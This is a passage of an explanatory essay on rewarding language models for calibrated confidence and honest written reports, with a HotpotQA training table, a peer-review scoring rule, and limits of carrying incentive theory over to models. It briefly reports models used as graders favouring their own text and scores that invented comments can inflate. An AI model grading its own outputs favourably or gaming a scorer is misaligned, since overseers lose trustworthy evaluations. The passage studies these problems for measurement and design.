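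The quadratic reward worked well on the kind of question used in training. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the relevant passages missing.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correct answers with quadratic penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

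The model stated higher confidence for a right answer than for a wrong one 69% of the time. Calibration error doesn't measure this, since a model could get an error near zero by always stating 62%. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects, where a typical gap of 21 percentage points remained. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

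### Scoring written answers

A written report can carry detail that no single number can, but rewarding honest writing requires a way to score it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* that if a language model scores a report by comparing it with a trusted one, invented comments may raise the expected score.

Wu and Hartline developed their alternative for courses in which students review each other's homework. A language model first lists the points that the instructor makes across many reviews, such as "the base case of the proof is wrong". For each homework, it then records whether the instructor agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't address it, and does the same for the student. This turns both reviews into short lists of answers that an ordinary scoring rule can compare.

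Suppose 20% of submissions have a wrong base case. Under the V-shaped rule in the version that Lu and colleagues use, the student's score for this point is:

| Student's review | Base case is wrong | Base case is right | Average if the student doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is wrong | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Says it is right | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Finding a rare mistake earns the most, and copying the usual verdict without checking earns no more than staying silent. But guessing loses nothing on average, so the rule gives a student who doesn't know the answer no incentive to stay silent.

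Wu and Hartline found that these scores ranked the reviews much as the instructor did, and matched students' overall grades better than the instructor's scores for the reviews did. Lu and colleagues later chose the scores for each point to be as close as possible to an instructor's while keeping honest reporting the best strategy. They assume that a student either knows whether a point is true or knows only how common it is, so they have no separate category for a belief like "the base case is probably right".

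The guarantee of honesty also depends on the language model reading both texts correctly. A badly chosen list of points can make the scores less useful, but it doesn't break the guarantee. If a company used the method for its specialist's reports, the specialist would earn nothing for noticing a danger that the trusted reports had all missed, because the points come only from those reports.

### Which premises carry over from people?

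The arithmetic of coarse answers and scoring rules applies to language models without change. But the models that Dai and Wang tested did worse with a scale from 0 to 73 than with one from 0 to 100. In theory the two scales should do equally well, because the labels on the answers are irrelevant.

The theory also assumes that the agent has one private number. A language model's stated confidence, its token probability and the share of its repeated answers that agree can all differ, and it isn't obvious which of them, if any, is the model's belief. A company can still use whichever best predicts the outcomes it cares about.

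The specialist responds to a bet the company offers her today, whereas a trained model produces the kinds of answers that earned rewards during training. A promise in the prompt to reward accuracy only adds text to the model's input. The incentive for calibration was strongest on questions like those in training, and a company that buys access to a finished model usually has no control over that training.

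The largest difference is that the company in the staffing example knew the specialist's bias, while a model's developer may not know in advance what tendencies training has produced. Rewarding correct answers can unintentionally make a model overconfident. Li, Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that models used as graders give unnaturally high scores to their own text, which matters if a company uses a model to grade the model's own outputs.

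Such a tendency resembles a bias of unknown size and direction. A company can measure it more easily in a model than in a person, because it can give a model hundreds of past cases with known answers. Suppose people grade 100 randomly chosen reports that the model has also graded, and the differences between their grades and the model's have a standard deviation of 0.8. The company can then estimate the model's average bias on such reports with a standard error of 0.08. It has to repeat this measurement for new kinds of report and whenever the developer updates the model.
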